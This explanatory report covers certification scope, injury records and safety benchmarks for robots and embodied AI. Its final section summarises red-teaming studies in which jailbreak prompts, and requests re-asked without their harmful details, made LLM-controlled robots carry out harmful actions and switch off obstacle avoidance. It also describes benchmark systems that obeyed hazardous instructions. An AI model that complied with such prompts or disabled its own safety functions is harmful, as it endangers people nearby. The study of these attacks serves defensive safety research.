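# Safety assurance and certification scope for robots and embodied AI

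## What does it mean to certify a robot, and what is certification scope?

Robot certification is formal confirmation that a robot meets a stated set of safety requirements. Many countries require manufacturers to show that a machine meets such requirements before they sell it, either through an outside body or by their own declaration. Engineers developed certification for robots that repeat programmed movements, usually with a fence between the robot and staff. It now has to deal with embodied AI, meaning learned systems that sense and act on the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems whose learned perception, reasoning and action run in a loop with their surroundings, which excludes robots that run fixed programs.

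Certification scope is the set of harms, causes, conditions of use and stages of a product's life that examiners assess. Because examiners never assess everything, a robot can hold a valid certificate and still pose a danger outside that scope.

### One accident, step by step

An example makes the terms easier to explain; the robot described here and all its figures are invented. It weighs 90 kg, moves on wheels and has one arm, which lifts boxes of up to 10 kg in a warehouse. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, controls both the wheels and the arm. Staff give it instructions aloud. Its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, and it needs about a metre to stop. A laser scanner low on the chassis sweeps the floor ahead, and a conventional circuit, separate from the model, applies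 the brakes when the scanner detects an obstacle within two metres. The owner runs a fleet of 500 of these robots, which all use the same model and receive updates from one server. Each works 4,000 hours a year, so the fleet operates for a total of two million hours a year.

A supervisor tells a robot to clear aisle four, where a picker is kneeling out of the supervisor's sight to reach a bottom shelf. The robot turns into the aisle at full speed. Its scanner does not detect her, and the robot hits her without braking, driving her shoulder into the racking and breaking her collarbone.

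The fracture is the harm, meaning injury or damage to health. The hazard, a potential source of harm, is the moving 90 kg mass, which had been present all shift without hurting anyone. The picker became exposed to it when she knelt in the robot's path. The hazardous event occurred when the robot kept going instead of braking. She might still have rolled clear, but she didn't. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's severity and its probability. The probability depends on exposure, on the hazardous event, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

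Suppose each robot encounters a person in its path twice an hour, its braking fails in one of every ten million encounters, and half the people then fail to get out of the way. The injury rate is 2 × 0.0000001 × 0.5, or one per ten million robot-hours. The fleet runs two million hours a year, so the expected rate is 0.2 injuries a year, or one every five years. Severity is a separate question that depends partly on kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. The chassis carries about 100 joules at full speed and 25 at half speed.

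The automatic braking is a safety function. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machine designers, defines this as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Reading barcodes is not a safety function, because a broken barcode reader slows work but puts nobody in more danger. Designers are supposed to reduce risk in a fixed order: first by changing the design (such as lowering the top speed), then with guards and protective devices such as the scanner, and last with warnings and instructions. ISO/IEC justified this order by experience, since even good guards fail or get bypassed and people do not always follow instructions.

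Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, and it is never zero. ISO/IEC defined safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. An engineer therefore cannot calculate whether one broken collarbone every five years is tolerable.

### Certification, conformity assessment and assurance

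BSI, the British standards body, describes conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a product does, or does not, fulfil specified requirements. For robots, the most important requirements are legal. The maker, a buyer or an independent organisation can carry out the assessment. Certification is one part of this process, usually a written statement by an independent organisation that the product passed.

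Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a safety claim. A draft ISO/IEC standard on assessment schemes presents conformity assessment as a way to provide assurance by demonstrating that a product meets specified requirements. The assurance extends only to what those requirements cover. If they cover a robot's braking distance and emergency stops, passing the assessment provides very little assurance about where its arm will put a heavy box.

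In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) criticises AI developers for a related mistake, treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm the intended behaviour could cause. A robot that promptly clears aisle four when told to is behaving as intended, but it could still hurt someone in the process.

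### Five causes of the same injury

The account of the accident left out why the scanner failed to register the picker. Five different causes would fit.

The scanner's laser diode may have worn out. This is a random hardware failure, and engineers have good tools for it because they can measure how often parts of a given type fail. They can fit a second scanner and calculate how often both will be broken at the same time.

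Or the software may have a bug that sometimes lets two processes write to the same memory at the same instant, so the newest scan is lost. Khlaaf uses this kind of error to illustrate a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or documentation can remove. All 500 robots left the factory with the bug. Adding a second scanner that runs the same code helps little, and an assessor can learn almost nothing from an average failure rate about when the bad timing will recur.

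The scanner may also fail to detect the picker when nothing is broken, because matt black overtrousers reflect too little laser light. ISO (2022), a standard for road vehicles, calls this a functional insufficiency, meaning a danger that arises because the system as designed cannot cope with the situation. It is an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified that the scanner must detect dark clothing, and a performance insufficiency if somebody did but the scanner falls short in dusty air. ISO conceded that both could be classed as systematic faults, but kept them separate for a practical reason. Methods for finding faults look for departures from the intended behaviour on the assumption that it is safe, whereas here the intended behaviour is itself the problem.

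The fourth cause is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a worker in a hurry might stack cartons on the chassis and leave a loose flap hanging in front of the scanner. The maker must still list this misuse even though the manual forbids it, because people in a hurry can be expected to do it.

Last, somebody may have done it on purpose, by aiming a laser at the scanner or by breaking into the fleet's server and changing its settings. Intent separates a deliberate attack from misuse, but some cases are hard to classify. A worker who tapes over the scanner because it keeps halting the robot intends to defeat a safeguard but not to hurt anyone. ISO's vehicle standard excludes intentional alterations from foreseeable misuse, so the tape probably wouldn't count. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being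 revised*, compliance software firm IBF Solutions' running account of changes to the general machinery standard, machinery assessors do consider how people might disable or bypass protective measures, so they would count the tape.

### Safety and security

Engineers have traditionally treated the first four causes as safety problems and the fifth as a security problem, with separate specialists and documents for each. Khlaaf describes safety work as keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security work as keeping hostile surroundings from harming the system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reproduces ISO guidance from 2018, separates the two on legal grounds. Sabotage is a crime, and crimes fall outside machine-safety legislation, so a safety risk assessment need not cover it. Under this guidance, makers should still take account of attacks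 that could affect safety.

There is a decent argument for separating safety from security. Bearings wear out the same way when a designer adds a sensor, but attackers adapt. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes safety as fairly static, with the maker doing most of the work before the machine is first used. Security keeps changing, so component suppliers, makers, integrators and users all have to keep working on it for as long as the machine runs. A single examination before sale therefore suits safety much better than security.

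The laser scanner shows where the split between accidents and attacks breaks down. It sends out light pulses and times their return, which takes about 13 billionths of a second for an object two metres away. Strong light at the right wavelength can swamp the detector, as low sun through a loading door might. A stray pulse at the wrong moment can look like an echo from somewhere else, and shiny stretch-wrap on a pallet might produce one. A person with a suitable laser could cause either fault. Feng and colleagues note that an adversarial pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perceptual failure in laser sensors generally. In both cases the braking circuit receives the same bad data, and the picker suffers the same fracture. The Bureau of Indian Standards' rule of thumb is that a machine with no interface to outside IT systems is not vulnerable to IT attacks, but this does not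 rule out a laser attack, which needs no network.

Drafts of the revised machinery standard are moving towards this view. An early one, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), excluded illegal misuse from the risk assessment but added that designers should consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. IBF Solutions reports that the August 2026 draft includes a note that a security breach creates no new hazard but can trigger a hazardous event. In the warehouse case, the moving 90 kg mass was already a hazard, and the attacker triggered the hazardous event.

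An attacker does change the injury estimate. The figure of 0.2 injuries a year assumed that braking failures are rare and occur at random across encounters, and that a person has an even chance of getting clear when the brakes fail. Unlike sunlight, an attacker can time a failure for when a person is kneeling, and one who controls the server can try this on 500 robots at once. So a safeguard against blinded scanners, such as stopping whenever the readings look implausible, may protect against both sunlight and attacks, but the failure rate that engineers measured for sunlight is almost useless for estimating the risk from attacks.

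### What a VLA model changes

A conventional warehouse robot might accept 12 commands at 40 locations. A tester can run all 480 combinations and compare each result with a written specification. With a vision-language-action (VLA) model, testers have neither a short list of combinations to run nor a written specification to check the results against.

Instructions become open-ended. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million billion five-word sentences, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, nobody can list all the sensible ones. The result of each sensible instruction also depends on what is in the aisle. Suppose a worker tells the robot to put a box somewhere out of the way, and the arm leaves the 10 kg box balanced on the edge of a shelf at head height. Ten minutes later it falls on someone. No part has failed, the floor scanner had nothing to detect, and no filter for harmful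 language would have stopped the request. Feng and colleagues warn that an instruction with no explicitly harmful wording can still lead to a hazardous action, because checks on text do not verify physical safety.

The behaviour comes from training on examples, and no engineer wrote it down. ISO singled out functions that use machine learning as especially prone to functional insufficiencies. These functions also make failures harder to sort by cause. Without a statement of what the arm should do with that box on that shelf, an assessor has trouble saying whether the placement was a fault or an insufficiency. Speech also makes it hard to tell misuse from attack, because a joker, a confused new hire and an intruder can all say the same sentence with different intent. A bad tendency in the model resembles a design fault because the whole fleet runs the same model, so every robot has it.

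Feng and colleagues distinguish functional safety (component failures), physical safety (contact with people) and behavioural safety (the system's own decisions in an open world). They argue that the later concerns add to the earlier ones without replacing them. The warehouse robot still needs brakes, for example, and ordinary engineering methods still apply to the brake circuit.

### The four choices that make up scope

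Whoever writes the requirements must decide which harms count. ISO/IEC defined harm to include damage to property and the environment as well as injury. ISO's machinery standard covers only injury and damage to health, and expressly excludes property, the environment and domestic animals. A robot that crushes a pallet of medicines has therefore caused harm under the first definition but not the second.

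The choice of which causes to cover is easier to overlook, because excluding a cause also excludes the injuries it leads to, even when everyone agreed to count injuries of that kind. ISO's vehicle standard covers functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms, but leaves cybersecurity threats to a different standard. Under rules like that, a safety assessment would not cover a collarbone broken as a result of a laser attack. This division may be sensible, provided that someone else does assess such attacks.

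Operating conditions are the places, tasks, people and speeds for which an approval holds. ISO has machine designers set the machine's limits first, and Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model without such limits is intractable because it has too many possible uses, and therefore too many possible risks. For the warehouse robot, the conditions might be dry level floors, trained adult staff and indoor lighting, which would exclude an open day with children in the aisles. Narrow conditions make strong evidence much easier to gather, but they also give up much of what the buyer paid for, since a VLA model's appeal is that it can handle tasks nobody listed.

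The last part of scope is which stages of a product's life it covers. ISO/IEC asked standards writers to consider a product from design and production through use and maintenance to disposal. For a machine that never changes, an examination before sale covers much of this. But seven months after the warehouse robots are delivered, the maker sends new model weights to the server, and by morning 500 robots with unchanged chassis, arms and scanners respond to the same sentence differently than before. If the scope ended at delivery, the examiners' evidence is now about a model that no robot in the fleet still runs.

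## How do robots hurt people when nobody is attacking them?

In most recorded workplace deaths involving robots, the robot moved under its own power and struck or crushed someone within its reach, often a person who had come to clear a jam or make a repair. Non-fatal injuries are more varied and include cut hands, broken feet and strained backs. Most of the workplace figures come from factory robots that run fixed programs, so they offer little direct evidence about robots steered by a VLA model. They do show how any heavy, motorized machine can injure people, although these injuries have been measured only patchily.

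### What people were doing when they were hurt

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read each account that matched, and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots accounted for 34 and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. The accounts of 24 deaths mention maintenance on the robot, and 17 of them describe the task. In 12 of those 17, the worker was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

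Jobs like these bring people inside the fence. The usual safeguard is lockout, which means cutting the power and locking the switch off so that nobody can restart the machine. Layne recounts several deaths that happened without lockout. In a case that federal investigators examined in 1984, a worker entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting the robot down, and the arm struck the worker. Another worker was on top of a robot at an injection-moulding machine, looking for tools, when the machine automatically began its next cycle.

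The closest case to the invented warehouse robot happened at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes a driverless forklift that stops and sounds an alarm when its sensors detect an obstruction, then drives on by itself once the obstruction is gone. The manufacturer told users to press the emergency stop before removing anything. A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm and, investigators believe, bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic without pressing the stop. He was outside the path the sensors covered. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed its job and lowered its forks, crushing him.

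The forklift worked as designed when it restarted automatically. Its designers relied on an instruction to keep people clear, although instructions rank last in the order of protective measures. If the forklift had waited for someone to press a restart button located well away from the forks, the coordinator would probably have lived even after forgetting the emergency stop.

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents from Korean records between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. Maintenance accounted for 43% of them, installation or preparation for 11%, and operation for 46%. Even the accidents during operation typically involved abnormal jobs, such as picking out a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

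Lee and colleagues gave unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the accidents. That label needs some care, because the forklift victim would presumably get it too, even though a different restart rule would have protected him. The researchers concluded that psychological and personal factors were underlying contributors to about two-thirds of the accidents. They also examined three companies' risk assessments for robot work. The assessors had listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical, but none of the assessments had evaluated personal factors. If the researchers' analysis is right, the companies had left out a contributor to most of the injuries they were trying to prevent.

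### Which parts of the body

US employers must report severe injuries to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in those reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, resulting in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, resulting in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

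Fixed and mobile robots injure people in different ways, roughly as their shapes would suggest. A fixed arm closes on a hand reaching into its work, while a vehicle hits whatever is nearest the floor. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which uses OSHA injury data to grade severity, lists pinching and pinning among the most frequent mechanisms with stationary robots. The invented warehouse robot has both wheels and an arm, so it could cause both kinds of injury, and its floor-level scanner would not detect a hand caught between the gripper and a shelf. Sanders and colleagues call for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

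In the Korean accidents, hands and fingers were again the most common injury site, at 31%, but the head and face accounted for 24% and the neck, shoulders and chest for 22%. A robot arm works at the height of a person's upper body, and somebody leaning in to look at a jam puts their head in the arm's path.

Insurance claims show what the milder injuries are like. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,399 claims that matched keywords and kept 1,076 after three reviewers read each one. About 85% were for medical care only, with no more than seven days off work, and 159 were for longer absences. One claim was for a death. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises, followed by sprains of the arm and back.

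More than a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts or loading a workpiece, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power. The robot's weight and how easily staff can reach the parts they service may strongly affect the risk of injuries like these, while its braking performance has no effect.

Payments totaled $8.3 million, and longer absences accounted for 91% of that. Six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work accounted for about half the total. Falls made up 10.6% of the claims but nearly 30% of the cost. A maker that ranked hazards by cost instead of frequency, which would put cuts near the top, would give much more weight to falls from machines.

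Three-quarters of the Ohio claims are labelled "collaborative". Suresh and colleagues used that label for applications such as assembly, welding and material handling in which a person worked with the robot. The figure does not mean that three-quarters of the injuries involved the newer, lighter arms that manufacturers sell as "cobots" for use without a fence.

### What the counts leave out

Whether an injury appears in these figures depends largely on who collected them. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same OSHA reports, explains that they cover only amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions, and come from 32 of 54 states and territories. The picker with the broken collarbone in the warehouse example would probably go home from the emergency department the same day, so her injury would not count. Michigan, which with Ohio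 had the most deaths in Layne's study, runs its own safety scheme and is missing altogether. The 77 accidents are therefore a sample of the worst injuries in part of the country, and cannot be used to estimate how common minor ones are.

Deaths are harder to hide, but they are still easy to miss. Schoonover and colleagues point out that injury databases had no standard code for robots, so researchers have to search by keyword. Layne suspects an undercount because the search would have missed any account that called the machine a "manipulator". In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, the industry writer Anandan (2015) used OSHA incident reports to count 27 robot deaths between 1984 and 2013. Layne used a different database and found 41 in a slightly shorter period. Both counts are tiny compared with the 4,585 workplace deaths that Anandan gives for 2013 alone, but this is weak evidence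 about the danger to people who work next to industrial robots, because most American workers have never done so.

The Ohio scheme covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Most very large employers insure themselves and so fall outside it, and some injured workers never claim because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system.

Under-reporting of this kind makes every total too low, and it distorts comparisons when reporting changes over time. Maintenance comes up in 42% of Layne's accounts from 1992 to 2004 and in 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, but the officials who compiled the census also began writing fuller descriptions, especially after 2011. Layne therefore treats the maintenance figures as minimums.

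The studies also lack a denominator, which is just as serious a problem. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may partly explain the decline, and they may be right. But they could not calculate a rate without reliable employee counts, and they had no count of robots or of hours spent near them. Layne counted seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, though worldwide installations are a crude proxy for the number of Americans working beside robots.

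The owner of the hypothetical fleet logs its hours and could easily calculate injuries per hour, a figure that none of the workplace studies had.

### Surgical robots

Injury rates are easier to calculate in surgery, because hospitals and the manufacturer count operations. The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. A surgeon at a console continuously controls the robot's arms and instruments, so these figures don't measure how well a learned model makes decisions.

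Manufacturers and hospitals must report suspected harm from devices to MAUDE, a public database that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to extract reports from 2000 to 2013 and checked the results by hand. They found 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions over about 1.75 million robotic operations in the US. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, electricity arced from instruments in 10.5%, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%.

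Deaths and injuries together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. But reports of all kinds jumped from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations to about 1,000 in 2013. Companies may have started to report more minor faults, since a sudden decline in the machines should have hurt more patients too.

The newest analysis, Hsieh and Huang's *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (2025), is much larger. It found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, a period with an estimated 15.9 million operations. The reports included roughly 8,800 injuries and 490 deaths, or 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations.

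The newer rate is about a third lower than the earlier study's, but the denominators do not match, so the risk may not have fallen by that much. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by US operations. Hsieh and Huang's 15.9 million looks like a worldwide figure, because Intuitive gives a worldwide total of more than 21 million patients since the system was introduced, with 3.1 million operations in 2025 alone. Many injuries outside the United States may never reach an American database, which would make the newer rate too low.

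Clinical studies give some idea of how much the database misses. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled published studies and found that a malfunction forced surgeons to switch to another technique in 0.09% of operations, or 90 per 100,000. Hsieh and Huang's figure from the FDA reports is 21.8 per 100,000. The gap is wider for operations that surgeons had to abandon. UroToday's *AUA 2025* (2025), a urology conference report, gives a rate of 0.07% from a study of 1.84 million operations, more than 30 times the rate in the database. Different definitions may explain part of these gaps, but they would have to differ a lot to explain all of the difference.

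The FDA's MAUDE database can miss most technical failures and still overstate how many patients the robot hurt. Paciotti and colleagues put injuries caused by malfunctions at about 10 per 100,000 operations, well below the 55.2 in MAUDE. The database includes suspected harm whatever the cause, so some of its injuries come from the surgery itself and would have happened even if the robot had worked perfectly.

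Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, found that most malpractice claims concerned human error. But in one case they describe, a robot arm moved spontaneously and tore a patient's liver, and the case was settled for $700,000.

The same denominator problem affects newer types of surgical robot. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* covers robots that help surgeons replace joints. The Australian regulator received 16 reports about these robots in 2024 and 48 in 2025. National figures for the number of operations existed for only two financial years, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from more surgery, more faults or more diligent reporting.

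### Driverless cars and humanoids

Driverless taxis have the best injury data of any robots that make their own decisions in public, because operators log every mile and US regulators require them to report crashes. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Over the distance Waymo drove, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the rates per million miles were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

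The largest of several adjustments in Waymo's comparison is for crashes that human drivers do not report. American researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, so it would take a far larger error to eliminate the advantage.

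The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It examined roughly 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), yet Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. The two analyses count different crashes over different distances, so both could be correct, but a buyer or regulator in Austin would want to know why they disagree. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects more generally that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through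 than data for human drivers.

A short driving record proves little about safety. Tesla told investors in July 2026 that its taxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Suppose that "notable" means an injury crash. At the human rate that Waymo uses, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would be expected to have about 1.4 over that distance (380,000 × 3.77 / 1,000,000). If crashes occur independently, a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have about a one in four chance (e<sup>−1.4</sup>) of having none.

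Much less harm from humanoid robots has been documented, and the best-known cases are near misses or allegations. A video that spread online in May 2025 showed a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a small crane with people close by. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He alleges that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that one malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance.

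Neither case includes a count of operating hours, so they can't show how often such incidents happen, but they are useful for identifying hazards. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting its motors, which would make a factory arm safer, can drop it onto the person next to it. A low wheeled robot mostly lacks this hazard.

### Injuries that robots prevent

All of these counts cover only injuries that involved a robot, so they cannot include any injuries that robots prevent, for example by lifting castings that a worker used to lift all day.

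De Simone and colleagues tried to measure the net effect of robots on workplace injuries and deaths in 15 manufacturing industries across 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019. ITIF, an American technology think tank, summarises their 2025 working paper as finding that a 10% increase in robots per thousand workers was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.07% fewer deaths. An industry with 10,000 injuries a year would have about 200 fewer, while the effect on deaths would be hard to notice. The study covered workplace injuries in general, so its results should already include any that robots caused.

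The benefit was larger in countries with strong worker protection, which suggests that robots alone did not produce it. Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years of robot use and fell later, as safety regulation took hold. They also cite a German study that linked robot exposure with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability.

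Keenan and colleagues report overall complication rates of 7.8% for robotic prostate removal, 11.1% for conventional keyhole surgery and 17.9% for open surgery. Surgeons may choose open surgery for harder cases, so the robot may not account for the whole difference. Still, the gap between robotic and open surgery is about ten percentage points, while the injuries and deaths in the FDA database amount to less than a tenth of one percentage point.

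These benefits matter to certification because people go on getting hurt in the old way while an approval process keeps a safer machine off the market. But an average benefit does not justify leaving in a particular danger that the maker could cheaply remove. The driverless forklift's automatic restart was a bad idea even if the forklift may well have prevented some collisions that human drivers would have caused.

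### When a harmless instruction becomes dangerous

The forklift behaved as designed in a situation where that was the wrong thing to do. Engineers could have found the problem by checking one restart rule. A robot that accepts plain language can fail the same way on almost any instruction.

Suppose staff in the invented warehouse have stacked cartons two metres high on a pallet. A carton in the bottom layer has started to crush, and the stack is leaning. From across the aisle, a supervisor tells the robot to add one more box, an instruction that would have been harmless half an hour earlier, when the stack was waist high. The robot places the 10 kg box neatly on top, and a few minutes later the box slides off. If it falls one metre onto the head of a kneeling picker, it delivers about 98 joules, almost as much energy as the 90 kg chassis carries at full speed.

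People can give vague instructions because the listener fills in the rest. A human worker would see that the pallet was full, say so, and start another. The supervisor may not have been able to see the lean and was relying on the worker to notice it. When a robot takes over the job, that unspoken check is lost unless someone has built a replacement.

Suppose a robot is told to stack a box on a pallet where a carton at the bottom has been crushed. To avoid an unsafe stack, its cameras have to capture the crushed carton, which may be on the far side of the pallet. Its model then has to predict that the damage could make a box at the top fall. Finally, the robot has to do something other than what it was told, such as asking the supervisor or starting a new pallet. The model has had little chance to learn this last step if every training example shows a request followed by its completion. If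 any step fails, the robot leaves the box on top of the stack.

A maker could deal with this pallet by setting a height limit that the arm cannot exceed, whatever the model outputs. Such a limit is cheap and easy to test, but it would not stop the robot from leaving a box in front of a fire exit or shelving drain cleaner above open sacks of flour. The maker could add a rule for each of those situations, but would have to think of them first.

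### Do current models notice?

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests that compares models' judgements with people's on situations a robot should avoid. The researchers used generative models to create these situations from sources including hospital injury reports and photographs of real places. They also gave the tested models "constitutions", which are written rules of conduct. With the best rules, which a model had helped to write, the answers matched human judgement 84.3% of the time.

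A score like that cannot be converted into an injury rate. The researchers filled the test with hazards on purpose, and nobody knows how often such scenes occur in a real warehouse, so the denominator is missing, as it was in the workplace studies. A model that misjudges 16% of these scenes might cause an accident every week in one warehouse and never in another.

ASIMOV mainly tests whether a model recognises a danger presented to it. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model takes precautions while carrying out a household task. It has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 safety risks, many of which arise only as the task proceeds. The scoring checks whether the model takes each precaution at the right point, so a robot that mopped up a spill after carrying a hot pan across it would get no credit for mopping.

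The researchers concluded that the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, lacked this kind of awareness. Prompting the models to reason about safety before acting helped, but often made them less likely to finish the task. In the warehouse, if the robot stops to ask about every box, staff will look for a way to prevent it from asking, and the maker will have created a new form of foreseeable misuse.

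*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests what should be an easier problem, because the instruction itself is dangerous. It contains 750 tasks in a simulated home, some safe and some hazardous. The most cautious robot-control system refused only 10% of the hazardous instructions that spelled out what to do, and changing the language model made little difference. Nobody was trying to trick these systems, unlike in tests of deliberate attacks. A model that carries out openly dangerous requests seems unlikely to refuse one whose danger is less obvious, such as adding one more box to a pallet.

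All three benchmarks tested models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do considerably better. Higher scores would still leave a good deal untested, because simulation omits parts of the task. In *SafeAgentBench*, for example, the model chooses from a short list of actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door, and the simulator carries them out. A VLA model also has to produce the movements, so it could correctly judge that a pallet had room for another box and then hit the stack with the robot's elbow.

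Simulated objects also have only the properties that somebody gave them. Real cardboard softens in damp air, and a carton labelled 10 kg may weigh 14 kg. A simulated stack will not start to lean after ten minutes unless a programmer has modelled how the cartons slowly crush. The accident in the warehouse example therefore could not happen in most simulators, and a robot that would cause it in a real warehouse would pass the simulated test.

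People are the hardest part to simulate. The workers in the injury records reached into machines to free a jam, climbed on top of them to look for tools, and knelt under raised forks because a piece of plastic was in the way. A simulated household where the robot is alone or the people stand still includes none of that behaviour. Accident investigators have documented many of these situations in detail, and drawing on hospital reports, as the ASIMOV researchers did, is one way to get them into a test. Restaging them with real robots and crash-test dummies would be slower and more expensive, but it would also test the brakes, the grip and the cardboard.

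## What have attacks on robots achieved so far?

Researchers have made robots follow hostile instructions and abandon a task when a particular object appears, and have taken full control of robots from nearby. Known attacks outside research are fewer and milder. Attackers have used home robots to spy on people, shout abuse and chase a dog, but documented injuries from deliberate attacks on robots in use are hard to find.

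How an attacker gets in largely determines what the attacker needs and how many robots one attack can reach. An attacker could get into the hypothetical warehouse robot in five ways: through the spoken instructions it takes from staff, its cameras and laser scanner, the examples its model learned from, its software and wireless connections, or the server that updates all 500 robots.

### Hostile instructions

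Anyone who can give a robot orders can try to make it do something dangerous. This takes little technical skill, but the attacker has to be close enough to speak to the robot or have access to its app. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) reports tests on three systems. The Unitree Go2, a robot dog on general sale, physically carried out the commands it accepted. The Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot in a laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan its actions. The third system, a driving model from Nvidia, only wrote plans for traffic scenes in short video clips. The researchers picked seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and requested each one five times. Of the 35 plain requests made to each system,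 three worked on the robot dog, one on the wheeled robot and five on the driving model. When another language model wrote and refined the prompts, each system complied all 35 times.

That is an attack success rate of 100%, meaning that every attempt produced the output or action the attacker wanted. A cruder method worked 34 times out of 35. After the robot dog refused a request, the researchers asked again without the details that made the action harmful, and it complied. Walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way, and the wording of the command doesn't show whether anybody is. The researchers concluded that such robots were not safe even with users who meant no harm. The same problem arises when a supervisor innocently asks a robot to add a box to a leaning pallet.

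They also got the robot dog's language model to switch off its obstacle avoidance. Nobody could do that by talking to the hypothetical warehouse robot, because its braking circuit is separate from the model. An assessor who only watched the two robots avoid obstacles in an ordinary test could not detect this difference.

The researchers had both physical robots on hand, and the attacks on them required that access. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that earlier hostile prompts often produced no physical action, and that the stronger methods need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target model. The robot dog is a partial exception, because the researchers could only send it commands as an ordinary user would and first tried their prompts on OpenAI's public models.

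### RoboJailBench and its 18 categories

Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, tested a much newer model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, against a wider range of consequences. To decide which consequences to include, they had a language model summarise ISO's standards for industrial robots and for robots that share a workspace with people. Human experts then removed categories that were too specific, merged those that overlapped, and added others from incident reports and earlier research. (The researchers list Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a source too.)

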